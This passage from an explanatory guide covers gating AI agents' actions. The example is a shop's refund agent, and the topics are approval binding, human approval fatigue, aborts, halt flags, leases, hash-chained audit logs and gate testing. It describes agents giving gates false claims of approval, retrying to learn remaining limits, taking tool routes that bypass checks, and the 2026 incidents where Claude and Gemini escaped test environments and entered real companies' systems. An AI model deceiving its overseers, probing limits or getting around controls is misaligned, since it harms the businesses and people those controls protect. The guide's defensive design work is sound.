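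### Binding an approval and letting it expire

Once the manager has decided, the gate has to connect her decision to one request. A simple way is to store a fingerprint of the call with the approval. The gate applies a hash function *H*, which turns data of any length into a short code that changes if the data changes, and compares the result when the refund is about to go out:

$$\text{approval covers the call} \iff H(A, a, o, x)_{\text{approved}} = H(A, a, o, x)_{\text{now}}$$

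If the agent changes £80 to £81 or substitutes another order, the fingerprints differ and the gate requires a new approval. The page the manager reads has to come from the same data as the fingerprint, or she may approve one refund while the system records another. A fingerprint of the arguments alone doesn't cover data they only refer to. If an argument names report.csv, the fingerprint has to include the file's contents, because the agent could otherwise replace them under the same name.

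An approval should expire even if the request never changes. The facts behind it can change, and unused approvals can accumulate as permissions that people forget they gave. The gate should mark each approval as used after one refund and reject any approval older than, say, an hour. It should also deny any request that nobody answers by a set deadline.

Coding tools often relax both conditions for convenience. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer. The longer approvals cover later commands that the user has not seen. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

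### Approval fatigue

People grant these broad permissions partly because they're tired of being asked. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 reports involved users who had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if that many were safe.

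Anthropic tested people's attention to permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with an obviously dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command, while Auto Mode's judge blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and used it to justify making Auto Mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a bad approval had no consequences for them, so people may do better with their own files. Still, the gap is large, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

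A smaller study is more favorable to human oversight. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group had to approve each action, a second had a model review the actions, and a third wrote rules in advance, marking things like spending money as "allow", "ask" or "never".

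The group with rules got an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unwanted actions than the group asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points fewer than the model. The rules rarely settled anything, because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask". People approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group.

Cutting the number of prompts is therefore not enough. Yan's participants supervised only 18 actions, too few to cause much fatigue, so something else led them to approve. The two differences also imply that people who judged every action did about as well as the model, unlike Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants supervised everyday tasks, such as sending messages and making purchases, which may have been easier to judge than shell commands.

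People may pay more attention when they review a whole task than when they review each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of individual permission requests, though they may reject a plan because it is poor work rather than dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask the user to approve a plan once instead of approving each step. The gate still has to check each step against the plan, because an injection can redirect the agent after the user has approved the plan.

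Watching the agent is a poor substitute for reading its requests. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. The shop's manager is more likely to review requests closely if the gate settles ordinary refunds from the records and sends her only those that need her authority. She might then see five requests a day, each with its evidence, instead of one for every refund.

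## How a blocked action is aborted and recorded

After a gate denies an action, it still has to undo any preparations and record the denial. It may already have reserved money, and the agent may have prepared other changes that assume the action will go ahead. A customer may also ask a week later why she was not paid, and somebody will need the record to find out.

### The abort in order

Suppose the day's refund total is £960 and the gate has reserved £30 for Ana's approved refund. The agent has also staged two changes, a new order status of "refunded" and an email to Ana. Just before the commit point, a supervisor sets the halt flag. The system then aborts the refund in six steps:

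1. It sends no effect. The payment request stays at the proxy, which does not add the payment key.
2. It discards the staged changes, so the order keeps its old status and the email never goes out.
3. It releases the £30 reservation, which brings the available amount back from £10 to £40.
4. It leaves the security state unchanged. The agent gains no permission, and no data loses a restrictive label.
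5. It sends the agent a bounded refusal, which is a short message in a fixed format.
6. It completes the audit record.

If the system released the reservation while the payment could still go out, Ben's £30 refund could draw on the same money, and the shop would pay £1,020. If the agent received the refusal before the system released the reservation, it might retry immediately and find only £10 available.

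A denial may change state in ways that make the gate stricter, such as raising a count of failed attempts, but it must not make the next action easier. *APPA (2026)*, a system that tracks who may see an agent's data, applies a similar restriction when someone makes an exception for a blocked call. The exception covers only that exact call, leaves the labels unchanged and does not carry over to the next call. If the agent starts a copy of itself, the copy doesn't inherit any pending exceptions.

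### When some steps have already happened

Discarding staged changes works only for effects that have not left the system. *Cordon* (2026), which treats an agent's work as a transaction, can roll back local files and data. It delays outside effects until the whole transaction is valid. Effects that have already gone out are left to audit or to compensation, a new action that makes up for an earlier one.

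*Atomix* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a trip and then fails to get the flight. How much the system can repair depends on the step:

| Completed step | What the system can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hold on a flight | release it for a full refund | nothing |
| Hotel reservation | cancel it | a cancellation fee |
| Confirmation email | send a correction | the traveller has read the first email |

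The usual method for such work is the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. Each step $T_i$ has a compensating step $C_i$. If the work fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

A rollback undoes steps in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. *POLAR* (2026) describes two agent systems that work this way. SagaLLM prepares the compensating steps when it builds the workflow, using logic that a language model generates. STRATUS keeps a stack of completed actions, which an "Undo Agent" reverses. *POLAR* objects that neither system lets people inspect the recovery path beforehand, so they can only audit a rollback after it has run.

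No compensating step can unsend an email, so the system has to hold it until the rest of the trip is certain. *Atomix* separates running a tool from committing its effect for this reason. The shop can apply the same rule by first running the steps it can undo and sending the email last.

Compensating steps are actions, so they also have to pass the gate. The hotel's cancellation fee counts towards the spending limit, and an agent that could cancel bookings unchecked could bypass the policy. If a halt flag blocks every action, it also blocks the cancellation, and the hotel might then charge the full price. The policy can allow a short list of compensating steps during a halt, provided that the system runs them and not the agent.

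Few agent systems can do any of this. Ding and colleagues categorized 435 works related to agents with lasting state, and they describe rollback as the rarest capability in that state's life cycle.

### The price of failing closed

If the state store is available 99.9% of the time, a gate that fails closed blocks all gated work for the other 0.1%. In a 30-day month, that is

$$0.001 \times 30 \times 24 \times 60 = 43.2 \text{ minutes}$$

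At 20 refunds an hour, the shop would delay about 14 refunds a month. But a gate usually needs more than one component. If the state store, the policy store and the audit log are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are available $0.999^3$, or about 99.7%, of the time, and the blocked time rises to about 129 minutes a month.

If the shop reserves, say, £100 each morning for outages, the gate can still allow small refunds from that reserve while the state store is down. The daily limit still holds because the £100 already counts towards it. But during the outage the gate can't check whether somebody has set the halt flag or withdrawn an approval, so this method is unsuitable if a halt has to stop everything.

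Even a working gate may lack an answer because it has no rule for an action. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate that rejects malformed requests, denies prohibited actions and sends any action that no rule covers to a person. In tests on 60,000 synthetic cases, the gate never allowed an action that it should have held or denied. Without the safeguard for actions that no rule covers, it wrongly allowed an action in 12.8% of all cases.

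In a second test, the researchers wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, and two people independently judged them. Both would have allowed the same 80 actions. VeriWeave sent 30 of those 80 to a person, which is safe but creates unnecessary work. The policy engines Cedar and Open Policy Agent, running equivalent policies, each also sent 30 to a person, so the cause seems to be the policies rather than the engine. The decisions of a language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the two people's in 146 of the 150 scenarios, and it wrongly allowed no actions. The model judged these cases well, but 150 constructed scenarios cannot show that it would never wrongly allow an action.

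A badly written rule can also block work permanently. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates, and one retail policy requires the agent to authenticate each customer first. The first version of the rule blocked several tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two that look up a customer's identity. Because the agent needed those two tools to authenticate the customer, it could never do so. *NOMOS* caught the deadlock when it compiled the policy and removed the two tools from the rule. According to the paper, the original rule would have prevented the agent from performing any action in any retail conversation.

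### How much the refusal should tell the agent

An agent that learns only that a call failed may try the same call again. An agent that learns why it failed can sometimes fix the problem, for example by asking the customer for a missing confirmation. *MetaPermit* (2026), an access-control system for agents, compared three kinds of refusal in 70 cases that combined an attack with at least one denial:

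| What the agent received | User's task completed | Attack succeeded | Task completed after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The condition that failed | 60.0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| "Tool call denied" | 52.9% | 0% | 32.5% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 2.9% | 34.9% |

The differences are small in absolute terms. Agents completed 42 tasks with the most informative refusal and 37 with the generic message, and the 2.9% is two attacks. Among cases with at least one denial, 70% had repeated denials with the generic message and 77% with silence. Repeated denials were less common with the detailed refusal. All the tests used one model, MiniMax-M2.7.

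Similarly, *LEANGUARD* (2026) found that adding an explanation to the refusal cut blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. Agents' recovery rate after a denial rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, which is still low. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. Explanations help when the agent can meet the missing requirement, but many denials involve nothing the agent can fix.

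Some systems go further and tell the agent what would be acceptable. *APPA* lists every alternative that the policy allows. For example, an agent that has read an internal customer ticket can't post to a public forum, but it may be able to post a version that an approved tool has cleaned. *Environment Steering* (2026) tells the agent which records to take the arguments from. In one example, an injected instruction makes the agent try to disclose the wrong social security number, and the system refuses and reminds the agent that it may disclose only the requested patient's number. The system then checks the agent's corrected call like any other, so following the advice doesn't guarantee approval.

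A refusal can also leak information. An agent that tries to read a protected file can learn from the error, "permission denied" or "file not found", whether the file exists. *Causality Laundering* (2026) warns that an injected instruction can make the agent disclose this in a later, permitted email. Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement, described earlier, avoids the problem by not telling the agent which rule applied, but this makes it harder for the agent to correct an honest mistake.

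A reasonable test for a refusal message is whether the shop would mind the customer reading it, since the agent may repeat it to her. For the £80 refund, the agent could receive "Not executed. Daily refund limit. Do not retry today. A manager can review the case." The message leaves out the £960 total because, if the agent knew that £40 was left, it might offer the customer a £40 refund that nobody had decided she was owed.

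### Limits on repeated attempts

A fixed rule gives the same answer to the same request as long as the state it reads doesn't change, so retrying a blocked request won't get it approved. Retries still cause other problems. An agent that tries £80, then £60, then £40 finds out how much it can still spend and spends it. If a model judge is involved, each retry is another chance for a mistaken approval. An agent may also repeat an action whose first attempt partly worked.

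*NOMOS* includes a case of this last kind. An airline customer confirmed a booking and the gate allowed it, but the booking tool rejected the data because of a formatting error. The agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the customer's confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. The block inconvenienced the customer, who still wanted the flight, but an agent that corrects a formatting error may also change something else, and after several silent retries the booking may differ from the one the customer confirmed. The gate could safely reuse the confirmation only if the request's fingerprint were unchanged and the airline's system confirmed that no booking existed.

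The shop can set a limit of, say, three denied attempts per order, after which the gate denies all further refunds on that order until a person looks at it. The gate has to keep the count itself, because the agent could reset a per-session count by starting a new session, as with the spending limits in AWS's Dogwood. Counting per order instead of per agent also limits the harm an attacker can do, because a customer who provokes three denials on purpose blocks only her own refund.

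The limit still allows the agent to turn to a different target. In an earlier experiment, agents that were refused moved to a separately approved test area, as instructed. If an agent tried an unapproved target, the gate would check that as a new request.

### A halt flag that survives a restart

A halt flag kept only in memory disappears when the program stops. If the gate crashes, the software that supervises it may restart it within seconds with the flag back at "not set". The flag must therefore be in durable storage, and the gate must read it before accepting its first request. The gate should treat a missing or unreadable flag as set.

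Killing the agent's process, as Summer Yue did when her agent was deleting her emails, has a similar weakness, because supervising software may restart the agent with the unfinished task still in its queue. If the flag is set, the restarted agent can propose the same deletions, but the gate denies them.

Restoring a backup can also clear a halt by accident. If somebody sets the flag at noon and a technician later restores the previous night's backup, the flag will no longer be set. The shop can avoid this by having every restored system start with the flag set.

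Setting the flag should be easy, because a mistaken halt only causes some delay. Clearing it should require the operations manager to log in, give a reason and confirm which halt she is ending. The confirmation matters if two alarms have gone off for different reasons, because she may have reviewed only one. When she clears the flag, the authority epoch goes up by one, so actions already queued have to pass the gate again.

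Some operators instead post a notice asking agents to leave. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) tested this with a server that displayed such a notice at login but still accepted the agent's credentials. The task was a harmless check of disk space. In one version, the agent's instructions also included a claim that the server's owner had authorized the check. Claude Code agents gave the notice more weight than this claim and stopped. This is encouraging, but unlike a halt flag, the notice worked only because the agents read it and chose to obey.

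### Authority that runs out by itself

A halt flag needs someone to notice a problem and set it. If the monitoring program has crashed, nobody may notice. The shop can cover this case by giving the agent authority that expires unless a supervising process keeps renewing it. Engineers call such a permission a lease. With $t_{\text{renewed}}$ as the time of the last renewal and *L* as the length of the lease, the gate allows an action at time *t* only if

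$$t < t_{\text{renewed}} + L$$

Suppose the lease lasts 30 seconds and the supervising process renews it every 10 seconds. If the process crashes, the agent can keep acting for about 20 to 30 seconds, depending on how recently the lease was renewed. After that, the gate denies every action without anyone having to intervene. A shorter lease stops the agent sooner but also causes more false stops, because a brief network fault can delay a renewal until after the lease expires.

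The agent must not be able to renew its own lease. The supervising process should renew the lease only after it has done its job, such as reading the latest alarms. A timer that renews it every 10 seconds regardless would keep the agent running after monitoring had failed. Copies of a permission also need an expiry time because, as Ding and colleagues point out, a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

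When the supervising process recovers, it can renew the agent's lease and the agent can continue, because nobody has found anything wrong. A halt flag stays in force until the operations manager clears it, even if every process is healthy.

### The record of the £80 refund

An audit record should let someone who was not there check whether the gate decided correctly. This is the record for the £80 refund, with invented details:

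| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Bound identity | refund agent 2, assigned by the platform |
| Exact request | issue a refund of £80.00 for order 5178 to the original card |
| State read | refund total £960.00 (version 212); no approval for order 5178 (version 31); halt flag not set (version 4) |
| Policy version | refund policy 14, with its hash |
| Verdict | deny |
| Reason | daily limit: £960 + £80 = £1,040, above £1,000 |
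| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:05:09 UTC |
| Actual outcome | no request sent to the payment service; total still £960.00 |
| Agent's explanation (claim, not verified) | "A manager approved this refund, and today's total is £200." |

The record has to contain the state values because the next refund will change the refund total. If the record contained only "limit exceeded", nobody could later tell whether the gate had read the right total. The version numbers let an investigator find the matching entries in the shop's other records.

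The agent's explanation is useful even though it is false, because it shows that the agent was working from a total of £200. The investigator can then check whether that figure came from an old note or a customer's message. The explanation needs its own field because a hurried reader could otherwise mistake "a manager approved this refund" for a fact. A language model that summarizes the log could make the same mistake, or follow an instruction an attacker planted in the explanation.

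### The decision before the effect, the outcome after it

The blocked £80 refund had no effect, so the gate could record it in a single entry. An allowed refund needs two entries. The gate records the decision before the proxy sends the payment, and the outcome after the payment service replies.

If the gate wrote everything afterwards, a crash just after the payment would leave money spent without any record of it. If it wrote "paid" beforehand, a crash just before the payment would leave a record of a refund that the customer never got. With two entries, the log shows how far the refund had got when the system crashed:

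| Entries in the log | What may have happened | What the shop does after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | the proxy sent nothing | the agent can propose the refund again |
| Decision only | the payment may or may not have gone out | it asks the payment service about this refund's identifier |
| Decision and outcome | the payment service has replied | nothing |

Until the payment service, not the agent, confirms what happened, the log shows the outcome as "unknown" and the reservation stays in place.

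This order makes the audit log one of the components the gate depends on. If the gate can't write its decision to the log, it has to deny the refund, which is why the calculation of 129 blocked minutes included the log.

### A hash chain with three entries

Someone who can edit the log can change what it appears to prove. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by including each entry's predecessor in its hash. VeriWeave uses the standard hash function SHA-256. With $R_i$ for an entry and $\|$ for joining two pieces of data end to end, the formula is

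$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, R_i)$$

Real hashes are 64 characters long, so here is a toy version that a reader can check by hand. Multiply the previous hash by 7, add the amount of the refund and keep the last three digits. The chain starts at 0. To keep it short, the log has one entry per refund:

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allowed £25 | 7 × 0 + 25 | 025 |
| 2. Denied £80 | 7 × 25 + 80 | 255 |
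| 3. Allowed £30 | 7 × 255 + 30 = 1,815 | 815 |

Suppose somebody changes the second entry from £80 to £20, so that the gate appears to have denied a refund that was within the limit. Anyone who recalculates the hash gets 7 × 25 + 20 = 195, which doesn't match the 255 in the log. If the editor also replaces 255 with 195, the third entry's hash no longer matches, because 7 × 195 + 30 = 1,395, whose last three digits are 395, and the log contains 815.

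The editor can also recalculate the third hash, which makes the whole chain consistent again. Deleting the third entry is even easier. The two remaining entries still have correct hashes, so a reader can't tell from the log that a £30 refund is missing.

Both tricks fail if the shop has kept the latest hash, 815, somewhere the editor can't write, because the altered chain ends in 395 and the shortened one in 255. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that a hash chain alone can't stop an attacker with full control of the log from rewriting all of it, so they require either a protected copy of the latest hash outside the log or a signature on that hash. With signatures, the attacker can't sign new hashes, but if older hashes also have valid signatures, the attacker can still cut the log back to one of them. The outside copy catches that too.

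The copy protects only the entries that existed when somebody made it. If the shop copies the hash every ten minutes, an attacker can remove entries written since the last copy. The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the gate wrote it.

### Replaying an old decision

If the shop lowers its daily limit from £1,000 to £900 in December, an auditor who checks November's refunds against the new policy would wrongly flag refunds that were allowed at the time. VeriWeave avoids this by storing a hash of the policy with each decision. To replay a decision, it applies the policy version in force at the time to the original request and evidence. The replay should reach the same verdict for the same reasons, because the gate uses no language model or randomness.

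In synthetic tests by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, removing this link between decisions and policy versions lowered VeriWeave's accuracy from 98.9% to 91.6% and raised the share of cases in which it wrongly allowed an action from zero to 6.7%. The researchers generated both the cases and the correct answers from the kind of policy that VeriWeave enforces, so these figures show that the link matters for such cases but not how often they occur in a real company. The gate handled a further 40,040 requests without a failure, and in a smaller test that included writing the audit record, it took about 10 milliseconds per request.

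The shop can also replay old requests under a policy it has not yet adopted. Before lowering the limit to £900, it could run November's refunds through the new policy and list every decision that would change, to see how the lower limit would affect customers.

A replay can confirm a wrong decision. If the refund total was wrong when the gate read it, the replay uses the same wrong total and gets the same verdict. The nightly comparison with the payment service's ledger can catch the error.

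### Do the records answer the questions?

Many companies already have logs of everything their agents do, and may assume that these will be enough after an incident. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tests that assumption. He asks whether the records of one decision answer eight kinds of question:

- Who acted?
- On whose authority?
- What did the agent request, and what did the system allow, block or carry out?
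- Which policy applied?
- What evidence supported the decision?
- Which data, tools or accounts did the action touch?
- Which versions of the model, the prompt and the tools were in use?
- How strongly can anyone verify all this?

The record of the £80 refund covers most of these but leaves out the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools. Someone investigating why the agent had the total as £200 would want those versions, so the shop should add a field for them.

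Solozobov generated 64 synthetic cases from eight kinds of record, such as signed ledgers and logs of tool-call decisions. For each kind, he kept one case complete and damaged the other seven in different ways, for example by removing the policy or making two identities contradict each other. Only 8 of the 64 cases therefore had enough evidence. He then tried five simple checks that a company might use to decide that its records are good enough:

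| What the check looks for | Cases accepted | Cases wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace linked to the decision | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A record in a valid format | 56 | 48 (75%) |
| A signed or chained ledger entry | 40 | 32 (50%) |
| Four kinds of document, all present | 8 | 0 |
| A validator made for that kind of record | 8 | 0 |

The result for ledgers matters most for the shop, because a hash chain is a ledger of this kind. The chain can show that nobody has edited an entry, even if the entry never included the policy or the approval. All three weak checks accepted every case where Solozobov had removed the policy, removed the chain of authority or inserted contradictory identities.

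The percentages depend on how he built the test. Seven of every eight cases were deficient, so a check that accepted everything would have been wrong 87.5% of the time. He deliberately chose the checks as weak examples and doesn't claim that real logs fail at these rates. The two strict checks made no mistakes, but the test set was small and artificial. His own method, which scores each of the eight questions separately, also accepted no deficient case, but it got only 56% of the individual judgements right. For judgements about what the agent requested and what the system did with it, the figure was 25%, so the method is a poor guide to which fields are missing.

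*Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out the method behind the benchmark, warns that companies could inflate their overall scores by choosing which questions to count. The shop could run a more direct test by giving an outsider only the records of a refund request from last month and asking her to work out why the gate allowed or denied it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of logs

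According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the EU AI Act requires AI systems it classifies as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation.

Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose and gives a minimum list only for certain biometric systems. These must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not require the fields in the £80 record or mention hash chains, policy versions or replay. A company could comply with its wording and still have logs that leave most of Solozobov's questions unanswered, although regulators could interpret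 the general traceability standard as requiring more.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

- From 2 December 2027, it applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as listed in Annex III of the Act.
- From 2 August 2028, it applies to systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I.

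A system already on the market by its date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the same duty on the system's provider. Both articles mention data-protection law as a possible exception. Data-protection law affects the design of a hash chain, because erasing a customer's name from an old entry would break every later hash. The shop can avoid this by putting a random reference in the chained entry and the name in a separate table, where it can be deleted.

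The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, but an agent that decides public benefits claims, like the one in the simulated benefits office, probably would be.

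## What the guarantee depends on and how to test it

If every route to an effect passes through the gate, the gate is intact, and the state it reads is intact, accurate and current, then nothing the agent writes to accompany a request can change the verdict the gate reaches from that state. The agent can still propose a different request, or make the gate stricter by reporting a problem.

Coverage and integrity keep the agent's words from affecting the outcome, but the verdict can still be wrong if the records or the policy are wrong. For example, the gate could approve a refund that should not be paid.

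*NOMOS* meets the guarantee's requirement about wording by design. The agent's claims never enter the store of facts that the rules read, and every rule has to use one of 34 fixed conditions that ordinary code evaluates. Whether the guarantee's other requirements hold depends on the deployment. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, and its guarantee does not cover routes that bypass the gate.

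### Routes that miss the gate

Uncovered routes often exist because two tools can do the same thing. The shop's agent might issue a refund with the refund tool, or use a general web tool to send the payment service the same request. *Metis* (2026), which describes a system that checks software agents' actions, points out that such tools may go through different checks, so a gate should report which routes it covers. Microsoft's (2026) security guidance for Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, lists agents' direct web requests as a risk of "governance bypass".

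*Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gate built into an operating system's kernel and counts 59 paths from the agent to the system, 43 of which pass through the gate. Of the other 16, ten reach nothing that needs a check, but six can reach protected resources, for example by sending messages or storing data. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the gate covered 100% of 123 paths, and the author withdrew that claim after the new count. The number of uncovered paths to protected resources is much more useful to an operator than the 73% coverage figure, because an agent can bypass the gate through any one of those paths.

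A list of paths can go out of date when somebody adds a tool. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) deals with this by assigning each kind of action to exactly one of five decision points and denying any unlisted kind. An auditor can then compare the code with the list.

Many developers instead wrap each tool in its own check. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), which measured whether agent frameworks stop actions when told to, warns that a tool without its wrapper runs unchecked without causing an error. Every violation it measured was an effect that had not passed through a check. Its fix makes the operating system refuse network connections from unwrapped tools. This covers emails, payments and software releases, which all go over the network, but changes to local files and shared memory need a further restriction.

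### Isolation that nobody checked

In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had reached real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April. The test prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing firm it ran them with. Claude gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

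Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), two of the affected organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them.

Google had a similar case in May, also in an environment run by Irregular. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular acknowledged internet access was unintentionally available. Irregular said it had since fixed the known problems on its side.

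Everyone involved relied on a statement in the prompt that nobody had tested. It described a boundary in the environment that no component enforced. Anthropic now says that carefully validating every internet path before the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Reading transcripts is a slow way to find such a mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, and six of them were involved in the incidents. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Trying to connect to an outside address from each environment before the first run could have revealed the open path. This test would not have revealed an unknown software flaw in a closed environment, which is how Anthropic describes the separate incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face.

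The models were not a dependable second barrier. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognized that the systems were real. Anthropic's newest model also stopped, but both models had already entered somebody's systems by then. Anthropic's oldest model continued even after recognizing that the systems were real.

### Flaws and defaults in governance software

A gate that runs with the agent's privileges may fail Anderson's requirement that the check be tamper proof, because code the agent runs could change the gate's files or memory. Microsoft says its Agent Governance Toolkit, one of the systems Peng and Wu compared with MasuGate, can run in the same process as the agent. That makes it easy to install. According to the documentation site *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, the toolkit works at the application level, not the operating system level, and the project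 recommends separate containers for stronger isolation.

Gates also have ordinary bugs. Microsoft's *Security* page for the toolkit describes a high-severity flaw in versions before 2.1.0. Invalid numbers in the budget settings could bypass the emergency stop for a whole organization, so agents could keep working after exceeding the budget. Microsoft fixed this by rejecting such numbers and making the stop permanent once an organization crosses its budget threshold. The same release fixed four faults in how the toolkit handled simultaneous activity.

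A correctly written gate may still enforce nothing if nobody has loaded a policy. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* warns that the company's toolkit allows every action in that case, so a developer could install it, forget the policy files and still see the status "governed" on the dashboard. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies anything the policy does not explicitly allow.

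Strict mode also helps when a tool's name doesn't match the rule written for it. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* notes that a rule written for one tool name does not apply if somebody registers the tool under another. In the shop, a rule for "issue_refund" would miss a tool called "refund_customer", but strict mode would deny the call.

### Wrong records and wrong rules

Suppose a warehouse worker scans the label on a returned box without opening it, and the shop's system records the lamp as returned even though the box is empty. The gate reads the record, finds a valid approval and allows the refund, as the policy requires. Nothing the agent wrote affected the verdict, so the guarantee held, but the shop still lost £30 because the record was wrong.

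A trusted program can also pass on false data that somebody else wrote. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, gives the example of a trusted retrieval tool that returns text written by an attacker. The tool works correctly, but that does not make the text true.

Errors in a policy are harder to detect than errors in records because there may be nothing to compare the policy with. *Agenra*'s monitor cannot enforce a requirement that its policy omits. Adding the requirement may not help either, because, as Shajari notes, a rule protects no one if the system cannot observe whether people comply with it. For example, the shop could not enforce a rule against refunds to dishonest customers, because it has no field for honesty.

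A policy can also fit one task and block the next. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) tested sessions in which a user made two requests and a model wrote the policy. The agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions when the policy stayed fixed after the first request, and in 41 of 60 when the model wrote a new policy for each request. But a model that rewrites the policy can grant permissions it should not, so the paper's method compares each policy with the previous one to find newly permitted tools or values. The shop can make the same comparison whenever somebody edits its rules, and have a person approve any change that widens access.

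### Harm within the rules

Even a perfect gate allows everything the policy permits, and some of that will be harmful. Microsoft's example is an agent that may read a customer database and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. It could post the customer list to a public channel without breaking either rule. The toolkit checks each action individually, so it does not detect the combination. Systems that track data, such as FORGE and Tether, can catch this case if the labels on the data are correct.

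Other harm has no forbidden combination to detect. If the shop let its agent issue small refunds without approval, the agent could give money to the wrong customers every day and never exceed the limit. The most it could lose this way is

$$£1{,}000 \times 30 = £30{,}000$$

in a 30-day month. The limit caps the damage but does not make any individual refund correct. When the shop chooses the number, it should choose a loss that it could bear if every permitted refund were a mistake.

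### Three tests on one refund

The shop can test most of the conditions with a single £80 refund. Assume that a refund of this size needs a manager's approval, and that the gate holds it if there is none. The tester replays the same call against a copy of the gate and changes one thing at a time:

| Refund total | Approval | Halt flag | Text sent with the call | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
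| £900 | on file | not set | none | allow |
| £920 | on file | not set | none | allow |
| £921 | on file | not set | none | deny |
| £921 | on file | not set | "A supervisor raised today's limit." | deny |
| £900 | none | not set | none | hold |
| £900 | none | not set | "A manager approved this." | hold |
| £900 | on file | set | none | deny |
| unavailable | on file | not set | none | deny |

#### Change only the agent's claims

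The fourth and sixth rows each add a false claim to the row above, and the verdict should stay the same. The shop could also adapt probes from *PolicyGuard* (2026), which tests a model that checks whether agents follow policy. In one probe, a simulated customer insists that a supervisor has already authorized everything. In another, the customer claims to have completed the required steps earlier in the session. A third puts false text in the agent's tool results.

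These rows need the recorded call because a live agent that reads the false claim may propose £60 instead of £80, and the gate might rightly allow £60. The tester would then see a changed verdict without knowing whether the agent or the gate had caused it.

#### Change only the stored state

A gate that always denies or always allows would pass the test on claims, so the shop also has to confirm that the verdict changes when the records do. The rows for £920 and £921 test the limit, where mistakes often occur. An £80 refund brings those totals to £1,000 and £1,001.

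This test also detects a gate that decides from the text and happens to be right most of the time. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) proves that no such gate can always be right. Take two requests with identical text, where the stored policy permits one and forbids the other. If a check that sees only the text allows such a request with probability *p*, its expected accuracy over the pair is

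$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - p) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever *p* is. On 64 constructed pairs, a check that saw only the text got 64 of 128 decisions right, and one that consulted the stored policy got all 128. The paper built the pairs to illustrate the proof, so the 50% is not an estimate of how text filters perform in practice. A better model would not help with such a pair, because the text does not contain the fact that separates the two cases.

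#### Disconnect the state store

The gate should deny the refund when the store is disconnected. The tester should then repeat the test with the policy missing, because software can handle the two failures differently. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while it evaluates a policy, but allows the action if there is no policy. The tester should also try invalid values, given the flaw in the toolkit's emergency stop.

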